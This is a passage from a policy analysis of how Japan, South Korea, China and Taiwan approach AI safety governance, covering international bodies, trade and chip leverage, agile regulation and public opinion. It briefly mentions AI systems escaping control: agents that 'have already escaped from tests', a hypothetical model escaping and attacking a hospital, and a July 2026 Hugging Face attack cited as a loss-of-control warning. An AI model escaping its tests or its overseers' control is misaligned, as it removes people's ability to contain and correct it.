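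China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports, and the foreign ministry said China was the first country to do so. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. It describes the organisation's work as exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, running joint research and education projects, and bringing AI into industry and medicine.

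Most of this is about development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists safe and ethical AI among the objectives, alongside wider access to AI services. None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect models or a duty on any developer. The conference also issued two plans, one on cooperation and development and one on the ethics of AI, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). For now, WAICO is best seen as an organisation that could write safety rules one day. China would have great influence over those rules because it hosts WAICO, promoted it and is the only identified member with frontier developers.

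### Seats at the United Nations

The involvement of the East Asian states other than Taiwan is clearest at the UN. Of the 39 experts on the advisory body that wrote *Governing AI for Humanity*, two were Japanese, two Chinese and one South Korean. On 24 September 2025 the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired a Security Council debate on AI and international security.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 over an American objection. They serve as individuals, and no more than two may share a nationality. A government therefore can't gain influence on the panel by having a large AI industry, and the number of members from a country is a poor measure of its government's engagement.

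South Korea has gained a more useful position in the dialogue. In October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed South Korea's UN ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, to lead preparations for the next round jointly with the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The meeting is due on 3 and 4 May 2027. Co-chairs can influence which subjects get time and which speakers governments hear, but they have to satisfy a very wide membership. The dialogue also has no power over companies. From December 2026, South Korea has about five months to get loss of control onto the agenda if it wants the subject discussed.

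China prefers the UN to smaller groups of countries and often says so. The UN suits China because many developing countries support it there and because the UN includes every country China wants involved. Japan has put more effort into the G7 and OECD, where it has a larger share of the votes and China has no vote.

### Where the claim holds

The table sets out the international record as of early December 2026.

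| State | Authorship | Membership | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Chaired the drafting of the Hiroshima principles and code; helped negotiate the Council of Europe convention | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris; signed the convention; leads the Friends Group; outside WAICO | Founding member of the institutes' network; joint testing; nominee on the International AI Safety Report |
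| South Korea | Co-hosted the Seoul summit; co-chairs preparations for the 2027 UN dialogue | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris; in the Friends Group; outside the convention and WAICO | Founding member of the network; nominee on the report |
| China | 2023 initiative; 2024 UN resolution; 2025 action plan; WAICO | Signed at Bletchley and Paris but not Seoul; in WAICO; outside the Friends Group, the convention and the network | Safety association outside the network; nominee on the report |
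| Taiwan | None of these texts | None of these groups | Evaluation centre, opened in 2023, outside the network |

Few governments have written as many international AI texts since 2023 as Japan and China, so the claim that East Asian states have been less active is wrong for those two. South Korea is harder to judge because it shared its main achievement with Britain and has proposed less on its own. Japan has also joined more of the international agreements than the United States, which did not sign the Paris statement.

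Taiwan has played less of a part in writing these rules, but calling it "less active" is misleading. Most of the bodies involved admit only states that their members recognise, and China would object to a Taiwanese seat in many of them. APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, is one of the few intergovernmental bodies where Taiwan takes part.

The content of the texts also gives the claim some support, because East Asian governments have rarely been the first to propose a safety measure that other countries then adopted. The specific ideas about severe risk, such as capability thresholds, outside testing and a promise to stop, came largely from British and American governments, companies and researchers. Japan and South Korea helped to spread them. China has written about human control in its own words, but its most widely supported texts are about development.

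It is fair to object that this standard is too strict, since hardly any government invents its own policies. Persuading dozens of states to accept an existing idea is also a contribution, and sometimes harder than coming up with one. But it is different from authorship, and a government that is good at persuasion may still depend on others for the next idea.

### Did any of these texts change what developers must do?

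The Seoul commitments have the best claim to have shaped later rules. Companies' promises in Seoul in May 2024 included publishing a safety framework, which only a few did at the time. Since then, California's SB 53 has made publishing one a legal duty for large frontier developers, and developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice have to write one as well.

It is much less certain that the Seoul summit caused this. The companies' own policies came first, and the lawmakers could have copied those directly. The summit probably mattered most for companies without one. Naver, for example, published its framework in June 2024, a month after the summit. The deadline also gave critics something to measure companies against. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by being slow to publish safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google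 said it was honouring them. No authority was responsible for settling the dispute or had the power to enforce the commitments.

The Hiroshima code has had a smaller visible effect. The EU AI Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when it helps to draw up codes of practice, which gave the Hiroshima text a route into European rules. The Hiroshima code and the European rules overlap on testing, incident reports and security, but they share so many sources that the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The OECD states that taking part in Hiroshima Process reporting does not amount to compliance with other frameworks, so a developer that files a report must still meet EU requirements separately.

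China's international texts have had the least effect on developers. Chinese companies answer to the Cyberspace Administration and must pass its tests to register their models, while foreign companies have no reason to consult China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative before releasing a model.

Schwab and colleagues argue that middle powers acting alone cannot write binding treaties that constrain frontier developers, but that they can build the institutions and procedures that support such agreements. They also cite Hodes (2026), who expects voluntary commitments to harden over time into shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. The Hiroshima reporting framework is a reasonable example. So far it has produced documents but put little pressure on developers, because they lose nothing by staying out. Japan could change that without waiting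 for the G7. Its ministries already require suppliers of generative AI to complete check sheets, and they could refuse to buy from any developer that had not filed a report.

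## How much do industry and alliances explain?

Neither Japan nor South Korea hosts a frontier developer, both are spending heavily to catch up in AI, and both are allies of the United States. Yet South Korea has a binding safety duty for the most powerful models and Japan doesn't, so none of these facts can explain the biggest difference between their laws. They explain some other things better, as alliances, for example, explain much about which states take part in which international bodies.

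### States that host no frontier developer

Suppose a model can help someone make a pathogen. It acquired that ability mostly in training, and if its developer trained it in California, the Japanese government had no right to inspect the training. Japan can't license the developer either, and can act only once the model reaches people in Japan. On this argument, states without a frontier developer regulate the use of AI because they can't regulate its development.

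Schwab and colleagues make this argument, and their mapping of twenty such jurisdictions seems to support it. They found nearly four times as many prohibitions on what people do with an AI system as on what a system can do. But the study excludes the United States and China by design, so the ratio can't show that states with frontier developers behave differently.

Anton Leicht makes a more political version of the argument in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He accepts that a government can set conditions for selling a model in its market, and that these can force a developer to change how it trains the model. But he expects that if a rule became a real burden, the developer would ask the US government for help, and the middle power would have to fear retaliation. He also thinks such rules work best when few politicians notice them, as with Europe's data protection law, and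 that AI is now too prominent for that.

Leicht would rather see middle powers prepare for misuse and economic disruption at home. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that most countries without frontier models will by default take on all the risks of AI and get very few of the benefits. This advice doesn't show why any government acted as it did. Japan and Taiwan have mostly regulated the use of AI, as Leicht recommends, but they may have had quite different reasons.

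South Korea's policy is hard to explain by industry. The country hosts no frontier developer, yet it has imposed a safety duty that also covers foreign companies whose models affect the Korean market. The EU has gone further with Article 55 of its AI Act. Governments can therefore legislate for models that companies build abroad.

Leicht could still be right about enforcement. South Korea's fines are very small and currently on hold, so no frontier developer has had to choose between obeying an expensive Korean order and leaving the country. A developer would probably write a risk assessment to keep its Korean customers, because that costs little. It would be much less likely to retrain a model for them, since the Korean market is far smaller than the European one.

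Hosting frontier developers makes it easier for a government to enforce rules on how models are made, but the government also has to want those rules. California hosts such developers and regulates how they make models. China has several within easy reach of its regulators, but as of early December 2026 it had no binding requirement that they test for weapons risks or loss of control. The US Congress hadn't passed one either.

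### Governments that are trying to catch up

A government that thinks its country is behind in AI has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly. Safety testing takes up a larger share of a small developer's budget than of OpenAI's, and any delay lets the leaders get further ahead.

*AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), from Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party, says Japan is far behind other major countries in AI investment, business adoption and talent. The party's response is largely to fund AI and promote its use. The paper cites a budget of ¥387.3 billion for fiscal 2026 to develop a foundation model for robots and other machines. The party wants this project to produce a basis for AI agents on a par with the world's top models by 2027. Because the party has pursued "the world's most AI-friendly society" since 2023, its government is unlikely to begin with fines.

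The same white paper complicates the argument. In it, the party writes that regulation alone can't make AI safe, but it also wants model evaluation, auditing and international standards, and it hopes to make trust a competitive advantage for Japan. Similarly, Haggard and McKinney advise American safety researchers to present safety proposals to Seoul and Tokyo as a way to make their countries' AI easier to export. If foreign customers want proof that a model is safe, a country trying to catch up could reasonably choose stricter rules.

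South Korea's ambitions are at least as large as Japan's. In July 2026, companies pledged about 800 trillion won for a new semiconductor cluster, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion*. Haggard and McKinney say the country is also building "sovereign" models, which Koreans would train and control rather than license from abroad. If wanting to catch up led governments to avoid binding rules, South Korea's law should look like Japan's.

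The catch-up argument explains the details of the Korean law better. South Korea's safety duty starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same level of training computation that Schwab and colleagues use to decide whether a jurisdiction hosts a frontier developer. By the outside estimates they used, no Korean company had trained a model above that level by 30 July 2026, so the duty could apply only to foreign developers. These estimates are uncertain because developers often don't publish how much computation they used. A better test will come when a Korean developer approaches the threshold. If the ministry then raises it, the catch-up argument will look much stronger.

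China's government wants to catch up with the United States and calls AI innovation its "first priority", which may help explain why its guidance on loss of control isn't binding. But it has also made companies test and register their chatbots since 2023, when Chinese developers had even more reason to want speed. Officials accepted that burden because they cared about political control. Taiwan's case is less clear. Its general AI law spares developers, and it is behind in models, but its chip industry, which supplies the hardware those models need, has the highest market value of any in the twenty-jurisdiction study.

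#### Stricter bills in less industrialised countries

Schwab and colleagues observe that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers in their sample, and that Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. This fits the catch-up argument, since a country with few AI developers of its own has little to lose from strict rules.

This pattern doesn't prove that a lack of industry causes strictness. Nobody has to comply with a draft, and its strict parts may disappear before it becomes law, so comparing a Nigerian bill with a Japanese statute makes Nigeria look stricter than it is. The sample is also small, and the researchers chose it partly for the languages they could read. The countries in it differ from Japan in many other ways, including how their legislatures work and how much harm they expect from imported AI. The EU, which is rich and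 wants AI companies of its own, has the strictest law of all.

Evidence from inside a single country would be more convincing than any ranking of countries. For example, if Japanese officials had drafted a requirement to test models and then dropped it after domestic developers complained, that would be much stronger evidence of industry's role.

### Who is in the room

Governments can influence a text much more easily if they are present at the negotiations, and many of the relevant memberships are older than the debate about AI. Japan could start the Hiroshima Process because it belongs to the G7 and held the presidency in 2023. South Korea, Taiwan and China had no such opportunity, however much their officials cared about AI safety. This explanation has an advantage over the other two because the order of events is clear, since Japan joined the G7 decades before there was any need for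 a code for advanced AI.

A country can take part in international talks on AI safety without belonging to the G7. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) names ten countries and the EU as participants, including South Korea, Australia and Singapore, which are not G7 members. All three are close partners of the United States, and that seems to have mattered more than G7 membership. South Korea also improved its position by offering to co-host the Seoul summit.

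China is not on that list or in the network of AI safety institutes that grew out of it. It attended the ministers' meeting in Seoul but didn't sign their statement, so it is hard to tell how much the allies excluded China and how much China preferred to stay out. A large country without a seat can also start another forum, as China did with WAICO, so exclusion has affected which forums China works in much more than how active it is.

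Taiwan can't lead an international initiative of its own, because it is outside the UN and few governments would risk a dispute with Beijing to join one. Even a US-led group that depends on Taiwan's main industry has not made it an ordinary member.

#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan and South Korea were among the seven countries that signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). An academic quoted by Fortune (2025) said the United States chose Japan and South Korea because they are central to advanced chip manufacturing.

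Importance to the chip industry does not fully explain who signed Pax Silica. Taiwan, the world's leading producer of advanced chips, should have been the first choice on that basis, but it was not among the initial signatories (Taipei Times, 2026). It signed a separate statement on Pax Silica with the United States in January 2026. Its importance to the industry did get it into the group's second summit in June, which a deputy minister attended as a "non-signatory participant", as Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026) reports.

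At the same summit, 35 governments signed a second text, on AI opportunity. Japan was one of them, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). The text bears directly on regulation because its signatories aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to growth over strict regulation. This slightly overstates the text, because the wording in the ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* covers only what signatories support, seek and intend, and rules out no particular law.

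The EU's example also shows that Pax Silica is compatible with binding rules. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026) and began enforcing its duties on frontier developers less than six weeks later. The AI opportunity text could still affect policy in Tokyo, because an official who opposes a new duty on developers can now cite it as a promise to Japan's main ally.

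#### The San Francisco Declaration

Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026 with the United States and seven other Pax Silica members: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan did not sign.

Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the full declaration, which is about protecting supply chains. The signatories want to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. The declaration defines sensitive technology as technology, including software and knowledge, that would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy systems and communications networks. The declaration uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, but a footnote explains that some participants use it to mean artificial intelligence, so the term is not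 evidence that the signatories discussed how to control systems smarter than people.

This kind of security is different from model safety. If a foreign spy stole a frontier model's weights from a data centre in Japan, the theft would clearly fall within the declaration's concerns. But if the model escaped from a test and attacked a hospital, the declaration would give its developer no duty to have prevented this or to report it. The declaration mentions the "misuse" of sensitive technologies only as a risk to the signatories' security, and it sets no test that a model must pass.

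Observers disagree about whether the declaration targets China. Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) says the signatories had China in mind, and the timing, days before a US–China summit, supports this. A source in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks* pointed out that the text doesn't single out China and said Pax Silica isn't meant to exclude anyone. Either way, the declaration proposes five working groups in which Japan and South Korea, but not China, would meet American officials. One would deal with "pro-innovation" policy. Another would deal with security and resilience, and could take up model safety if a member asked.

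Alliances have probably had a more direct effect on technical work. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) says the deals would refocus the American testing centre's partnerships with the two allies' safety institutes on "metrology and standards innovation". Metrology is the science of measurement. Evaluators badly need better measurements, so this focus isn't in itself a retreat from safety. But it doesn't address what a government should do when a model fails a test, and Japan and South Korea will have to raise that question themselves if they want an answer.

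### American trade pressure

The United States can also influence its allies' rules by threatening tariffs on their exports. Its main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US trade representative investigate foreign practices that burden American commerce and respond with tariffs. According to the Korea Herald's *Why Korea faces another US tariff fight*, Washington has relied more on Section 301 since the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's broad "reciprocal" tariffs in February 2026. Of ten investigations completed since 2017, five led to enforcement.

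South Korea has faced this pressure over digital rules. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods from 15% to 25%, blaming the slow passage of a bill on Korean investment in the United States. But about two weeks earlier, the US embassy had written to the Korean government to complain about digital regulation, as Lee (2026) reports in *Trump's tariff threats leave Korea awash in speculation, short on answers*. Korean officials played down the link. The industry ministry said the letter had no direct connection to the investment deal, and on 12 February the trade minister told reporters that digital rules were "not something to worry about", according to Lee (2026) in *Trade minister urges swift passage of critical investment bill*. Because tariff talks were under way, the minister had reason to say this whether or not it was true.

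American complaints about digital regulation give little reason to think that US threats explain the weakness of AI safety rules in Japan and South Korea. The Korea Herald's *US Section 301 probe puts Korea's digital rules in spotlight* lists the Korean policies at issue: a bill on online platforms, limits on exporting map data, network fees, a disinformation law and possible fines over app-store payments. The AI Basic Act is not on the list. The Korea Times (2026) reported that in April the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU, but his remark is too vague to link to any AI law.

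The 2026 edition of the US trade representative's annual report on foreign trade barriers lists the EU AI Act as a barrier, according to the American advocacy group Public Citizen. The report also criticises Japan's subsidies for domestic AI and South Korea's procurement. ZDNet Korea's *쇠고기 넘어 GPU·클라우드까지…美, 韓 첨단 디지털 산업 '통상 전선' 확대* explains that the complaint about South Korea is that its science ministry let only domestic firms bid to supply AI chips and cloud computing. The ministry replied that the restriction applied only to one supplementary budget and that Amazon's cloud business had since won a similar contract. In both countries, Washington objected to help for local industry and did not mention safety duties.

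The dates don't fit well either, because both countries passed their AI laws before the threats of 2026. The US more plausibly influenced the Korean Enforcement Decree, because officials drafted it during the 2025 tariff negotiations and it took effect the same month as the embassy's letter. But nothing in the public record ties a particular provision to a US demand.

American trade pressure can still affect Korean rules without leaving evidence. Korean officials may avoid copying the stricter parts of the EU's AI law because they can see that the law is on an American list of trade barriers. The ministry's planned notice on incident reports could test whether such pressure matters, since American companies would probably have to file many of the reports. If Seoul weakens the notice after American complaints, the evidence for the influence of trade pressure will be much stronger than it is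 now.

### Leverage from the chip supply chain

One could object that East Asian states are much stronger than they look, because American developers can't train frontier models without hardware from the region. Haggard and McKinney argue that standards "set at supply chain chokepoints carry weight far beyond their borders". In principle, a government could let companies export a vital component only if the final user met a safety condition.

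The table shows what companies in each state supply, along with a hypothetical condition for each.

| State | What its companies control | A condition the government could set |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | The overwhelming majority of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | Buyers pass on a duty to report very large training runs |
| Taiwan | The leading share of advanced chip production | Chips go only to data centres that require outside safety tests of frontier models |
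| Japan | 28% of chipmaking equipment, 78% of photoresist (the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits) and 53% of silicon wafers | Equipment and materials go only to chipmakers that apply similar terms |
| China | 91% of refining of the rare earths used in magnets, as of 2024 | Export licences depend on agreed rules for testing models |

The Japanese figures come from the Liberal Democratic Party's white paper, and the Chinese figure is an International Energy Agency estimate cited by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

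South Korea might license memory exports on the condition that any developer planning to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP lets outside evaluators test its model before release. A memory maker sells to a chip designer, which sells finished processors to a cloud company, which rents them to a developer, so the licence would require each buyer to put the same term in its contract with the next. If the developer refused the tests, the memory maker would stop the next shipment.

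This has some practical problems. The Korean government would need to know what happens in data centres it can't enter, and a cloud company may serve thousands of customers who have done nothing wrong. The threat would also come too late for existing models, because chips already in a data centre keep working after the shipments stop.

As of early December 2026, no East Asian government was known to have attached a condition of this kind, and the main reasons are political. Leicht accepts that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". South Korea's economy depends on selling memory chips. South Korea and Japan also rely on the United States for defence, and American companies have the largest share of the chipmaking equipment market, so Washington could retaliate in many ways.

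Washington is already sensitive about Korean memory chips. On 25 November 2026 the US trade representative proposed tariffs of up to 15% on Korean goods, with a possible rise to 25%. It complained, among other things, that South Korea's government was helping its chipmakers expand too much, which it said increased American dependence on Korean suppliers. Korea's industry ministry rejected much of the finding, according to The Korea Times' *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity* (2026), and a public hearing will follow on 25 January. Since Washington is threatening tariffs partly because South Korea makes too many chips, it would hardly tolerate a Korean refusal to sell them.

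Acting alone would also be risky because competitors could take the business. Joint action by South Korea, Japan and Taiwan would be much stronger, but each would be tempted to make a private deal with Washington. Leicht makes a similar criticism of a plan by two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for middle powers to jointly threaten American digital infrastructure. He thinks the plan offers "great rewards for defection" and no way to back out. Blocking exports is milder than sabotage, but the temptation to defect would be just as strong.

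These governments have also shown little interest in using chip supplies as leverage for AI safety. Japan's ruling party wants the country to be "indispensable" to the AI supply chain, but it presents this as a matter of economic security, and its chip industry proposals concern research, investment and reliable supply. In the San Francisco Declaration, Japan and South Korea promised to help counter economic coercion and supply disruptions, and the US government would probably describe a chip embargo as both, even if its purpose were safety. China has been more willing to restrict exports, including rare earths, but it has used the restrictions to bargain over trade and technology.

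Haggard and McKinney don't explain how South Korea's large share of the memory market would give it influence over how developers test their models. Buying Korean memory doesn't subject a company to Korean AI law, which reaches a developer only if its conduct affects the Korean market. For now, South Korea's legal power over frontier developers comes from their users in the country.

Japan and South Korea could use their position at less risk by asking for information. Pax Silica's proposed group on security and resilience would be a natural place to request incident reports and test results on American models in return for cooperation on supply. The US government could refuse, but it needs both countries and is unlikely to impose a tariff on either over a polite request.

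## How much do legal tradition, culture and expert communities explain?

Writers on Japan often attribute its AI law to its legal habits or culture. Legal habits explain some of the difference between Japan and South Korea, mainly in the form of their rules. The cultural explanation looks much weaker when Japan is compared with South Korea and China. A shortage of safety researchers probably explains why East Asian governments have rarely been the first to propose a safety measure.

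### The case for agile governance

Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer and former official at Japan's economy ministry, is a leading advocate of agile governance, in which the law sets goals and officials issue guidance on how to meet them, which they revise often. In the CSIS interview *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, he contrasts it with top-down "command and control" regulation. Advocates argue that AI changes faster than a parliament can amend a statute, so a detailed law would soon require the wrong things.

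CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* describes Japan's AI Promotion Act as setting up a cycle. The government writes a plan, and ministries, companies and researchers carry it out. Officials then study how people use AI and where it has infringed someone's rights, and they revise the plan or the guidelines. Older laws still apply, so the regulator can punish a company under data protection law if its chatbot leaks customers' personal data.

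Japan and the EU therefore differ in what can trigger enforcement. The EU can act against a company that skips a required step, such as a risk assessment, even if nobody has been hurt. In Japan, as CSIS explains, enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred.

This works well for self-driving vehicles. Japan already had vehicle safety rules and officials who knew the subject, and crashes are common enough to learn from. Legal reforms allowed unmanned vehicles on public roads in 2020 (Ichikawa 2025, *Norms in New Technological Domains*). The government has also reviewed 8,162 provisions that required people to do tasks such as inspecting equipment by eye, and by the end of May 2025 it had revised about 98% of them. Companies can now use AI for many of these tasks, although CSIS points out that the reforms leave open how good the AI must be and who is liable if it fails.

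Voluntary guidance also depends on companies wanting to follow it. Ichikawa thinks it may work in Japan because most businesses there accept such norms as part of their relationship with the government. Reputation adds some pressure, since a company can lose customers if a ministry publicises its refusal to cooperate, even without a fine. But guidelines often don't reach small firms, as Ichikawa acknowledges, and people who intend harm will ignore them.

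### Rare and very large harms

Officials can learn from harmful outcomes when these are frequent and fairly small. But suppose there is a 1% chance each year of someone using AI to kill thousands of people. The chance of ten years passing without such an attack is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Officials who revised their guidance only after an attack would probably leave it unchanged for a decade, and thousands of people would die in the first attack.

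Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, makes a similar objection. He lists agile governance among the reasons Japan tends to be passive about existential risks (threats to human survival). He thinks its emphasis on flexible responses often delays measures against long-term dangers.

A lawyer and founding member of AI Safety Tokyo defended the agile approach in *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. (Alignment means making AI systems do what people intend.) The lawyer thinks abstract arguments tend to point to a small chance of one very specific disaster, which many people find hard to act on. In the lawyer's view, arguments about concrete situations can start from the same premises and point to a high chance of social disruption, which gives a government an urgent reason to gather information. The lawyer expects both kinds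 of argument to lead to similar actions if the case for existential risk is sound.

This is a good reply for near misses. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gave governments a warning about loss of control without a catastrophe. But officials can learn only from incidents they hear about, and no Japanese law requires developers to report them. CSIS suggests that officials investigating advanced models could use the Hiroshima Process reports, but these are voluntary. Compulsory incident reporting would suit agile governance better than most binding rules, because it would give officials the facts they need to revise their guidance and would not fix any technical requirement in law.

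The approach also needs officials who understand the facts as they emerge. Ichikawa says only the communications and economy ministries have any expertise in AI and that the Cabinet Office, which writes strategy for the whole government, mostly borrows staff from those two. Outsiders could make up for some of this shortage, but they would need to know what the government was considering. In CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (February 2025), Habuka criticised the government's AI Policy Study Group for holding closed discussions and called for a transparent process.

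### Legal tradition in the four states

Ichikawa also makes the stronger claim that precautionary rules are "quite difficult to enact in the Japanese legal system", but Japan does regulate in advance in some other fields. It approves new medicines before companies can sell them. Since 1973 it has also required an assessment of new chemicals before companies make or import them, though it adopted this rule only after contaminated cooking oil poisoned many people.

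Japan also came closer to regulating AI developers than its final law suggests. In February 2024 a project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill with notification and reporting requirements for businesses working on advanced AI. The bill that the cabinet sent to parliament a year later contained no such requirements. Japan's legal tradition had not changed in the meantime, but international attitudes to AI regulation had. Ichikawa thinks the party outlined its bill mainly to avoid criticism for having inadequate laws if advanced AI caused trouble somewhere in the world. By early 2025 the new US administration was promoting innovation over regulation, so Japan had less reason to expect that criticism. This explanation is only an inference from the dates, but it fits them better than legal tradition does.

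Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have civil-law systems with strong German influence, so the broad type of legal system doesn't distinguish them either. They differ more in how readily they put technology policy into statutes. South Korea and Taiwan were already doing so when Japan's ministries were issuing principles and guidelines for AI. Taiwan passed laws on experiments with unmanned vehicles and financial technology in 2018, and South Korea passed a framework act on "intelligent informatization" in 2020.

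Differences in how readily states legislate help to explain why South Korea wrote a detailed statute and Japan relied on guidance, but not what South Korea put in the statute. Taiwan also legislates readily, yet it has no safety duty that depends on a model's capabilities. China's internet regulator writes rules readily too, but that doesn't explain why its rules deal more with content than with weapons or loss of control.

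### Friendly robots and fear of AI

Ichikawa distinguishes "real social risks" from risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Real social risks come from using a technology in ways that conflict with shared norms, such as safety and human rights. The fear about AGI is that today's AI will develop into something that threatens humanity's survival. Ichikawa associates this fear with the "hype" stage just before a technology spreads, and argues that Japan's soft law exists mainly because the Japanese don't share the fear.

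Ichikawa attributes this to religion and popular culture. In Christianity, on this account, only God can create intelligent beings, so a person who tries commits blasphemy and may cause a catastrophe. Shinto and Buddhism allow for life and intelligence in all things, which makes a thinking machine less alarming. Western stories treat robots as a threat, while Japanese stories treat them as friends. CSIS similarly links the EU's requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI to a view of AI as strictly a tool, and thinks Japan is more comfortable with a "horizontal relationship" between people and AI.

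Some important dangers don't fit the two categories well. A model doesn't have to be AGI to help someone make a pathogen, and agents have already escaped from tests. An official who uses these categories might put both dangers under AGI and conclude that they can wait.

Ichikawa also counted how many sentences in each government's AI strategy were about governance. The share was 65% for the EU, 26% for the United States, 24% for the United Kingdom and 2.5% for Japan. These figures exaggerate the difference because the documents had different purposes. The EU's was a 2020 white paper that set out options for regulation. Japan's was a 2022 strategy for getting people to use AI, and the economy ministry had published separate governance guidelines three months earlier.

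*Reconciling tradition and innovation* (Nakayama 2024), a World Economic Forum article, draws the opposite conclusion from Japanese culture, warning that an "ingrained aversion to risk" could hold back Japanese AI. A culture can combine a love of robots with an aversion to risk, but an account of Japanese culture that includes both could fit a strict law as easily as a permissive one.

### What the surveys found

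If a relaxed public leads to soft rules, countries whose people worry less about AI should have weaker AI laws. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center study, allows a rough test. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The American results for this question come from a separate survey of 5,023 adults in June.

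The last column adds whether developers of the most powerful models have binding safety duties nationwide.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Trust own country to regulate AI | Binding safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 44% | No |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 70% | Yes, through EU law |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 41% | No |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 55% | Yes |

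Public worry about AI does not by itself explain why governments regulate frontier developers. South Koreans were the least worried of the 25 populations surveyed, yet their country has the binding duty that Japan lacks. Americans were among the most worried but have no comparable federal law. Japanese and Germans gave almost identical answers, though Germany is bound by the EU's AI Act. German opinion had only a small part in shaping that Act, which also covers Italy, where half of people were mainly concerned about AI.

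Japanese respondents were less worried than those in the median country, where 34% were mainly concerned, so Ichikawa's claim has some support. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, not AGI. Respondents might have been thinking of chatbots or job applications, and someone who likes both could still fear a superintelligent machine. The survey therefore can't show whether Japanese people are unusually calm about human extinction. Ichikawa's evidence for that is the views of Japanese governance researchers, which is weaker than a survey asking about extinction would be.

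Surveys by the polling company Ipsos give some reason to doubt that the Japanese are optimistic about AI. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan*, published in March 2026, uses the 2024 edition, which covered more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries, including about 1,000 in Japan. Japanese respondents had little confidence that AI would improve their lives or society over the next three to five years. Chinese respondents were much more hopeful, and South Koreans were too in some respects. The foundation suggests three causes: a bleak economic outlook, low trust in institutions and little experience of AI. Only about 19% of employees in Japan used AI at work, according to an OECD survey it cites, compared with 30–55% in the other countries with data.

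These results can be consistent with Pew's, because people who expect AI to do little for them may be neither excited nor very frightened. But this would be indifference, not the affection for machines that the cultural explanation describes.

Even if the Japanese public is calm about AI, it hasn't asked for soft law. In a Kyodo News poll from April 2023, nearly 70% wanted AI development to be regulated, but two years later the government chose to promote it. This suggests that officials and politicians had their own reasons, and that public attitudes at most made their choice easier.

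China's approach is even harder to explain by culture. Its people are optimistic about AI, but its government checks chatbots before release and has written at length about models escaping human control. Pew's figures don't cover China or Taiwan.

Opinion may also have changed since these surveys. The newest Ipsos results in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) come from a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. Of these, 52% said AI products made them nervous, up two percentage points from a year earlier. The attack on Hugging Face came more than a year after the survey and made the front page of a major Japanese newspaper.

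Culture may affect how Japanese researchers think about extreme risk more than it affects the law. Yamakawa and two colleagues have proposed a field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, which asks how humanity could survive and keep its values in a world where a superintelligence has dominant influence. A participant in *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan* links this interest in coexistence to Japan's animist and polytheist traditions. The three researchers take the danger very seriously, so those traditions don't necessarily make people complacent.

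### Conflicting values or misunderstanding?

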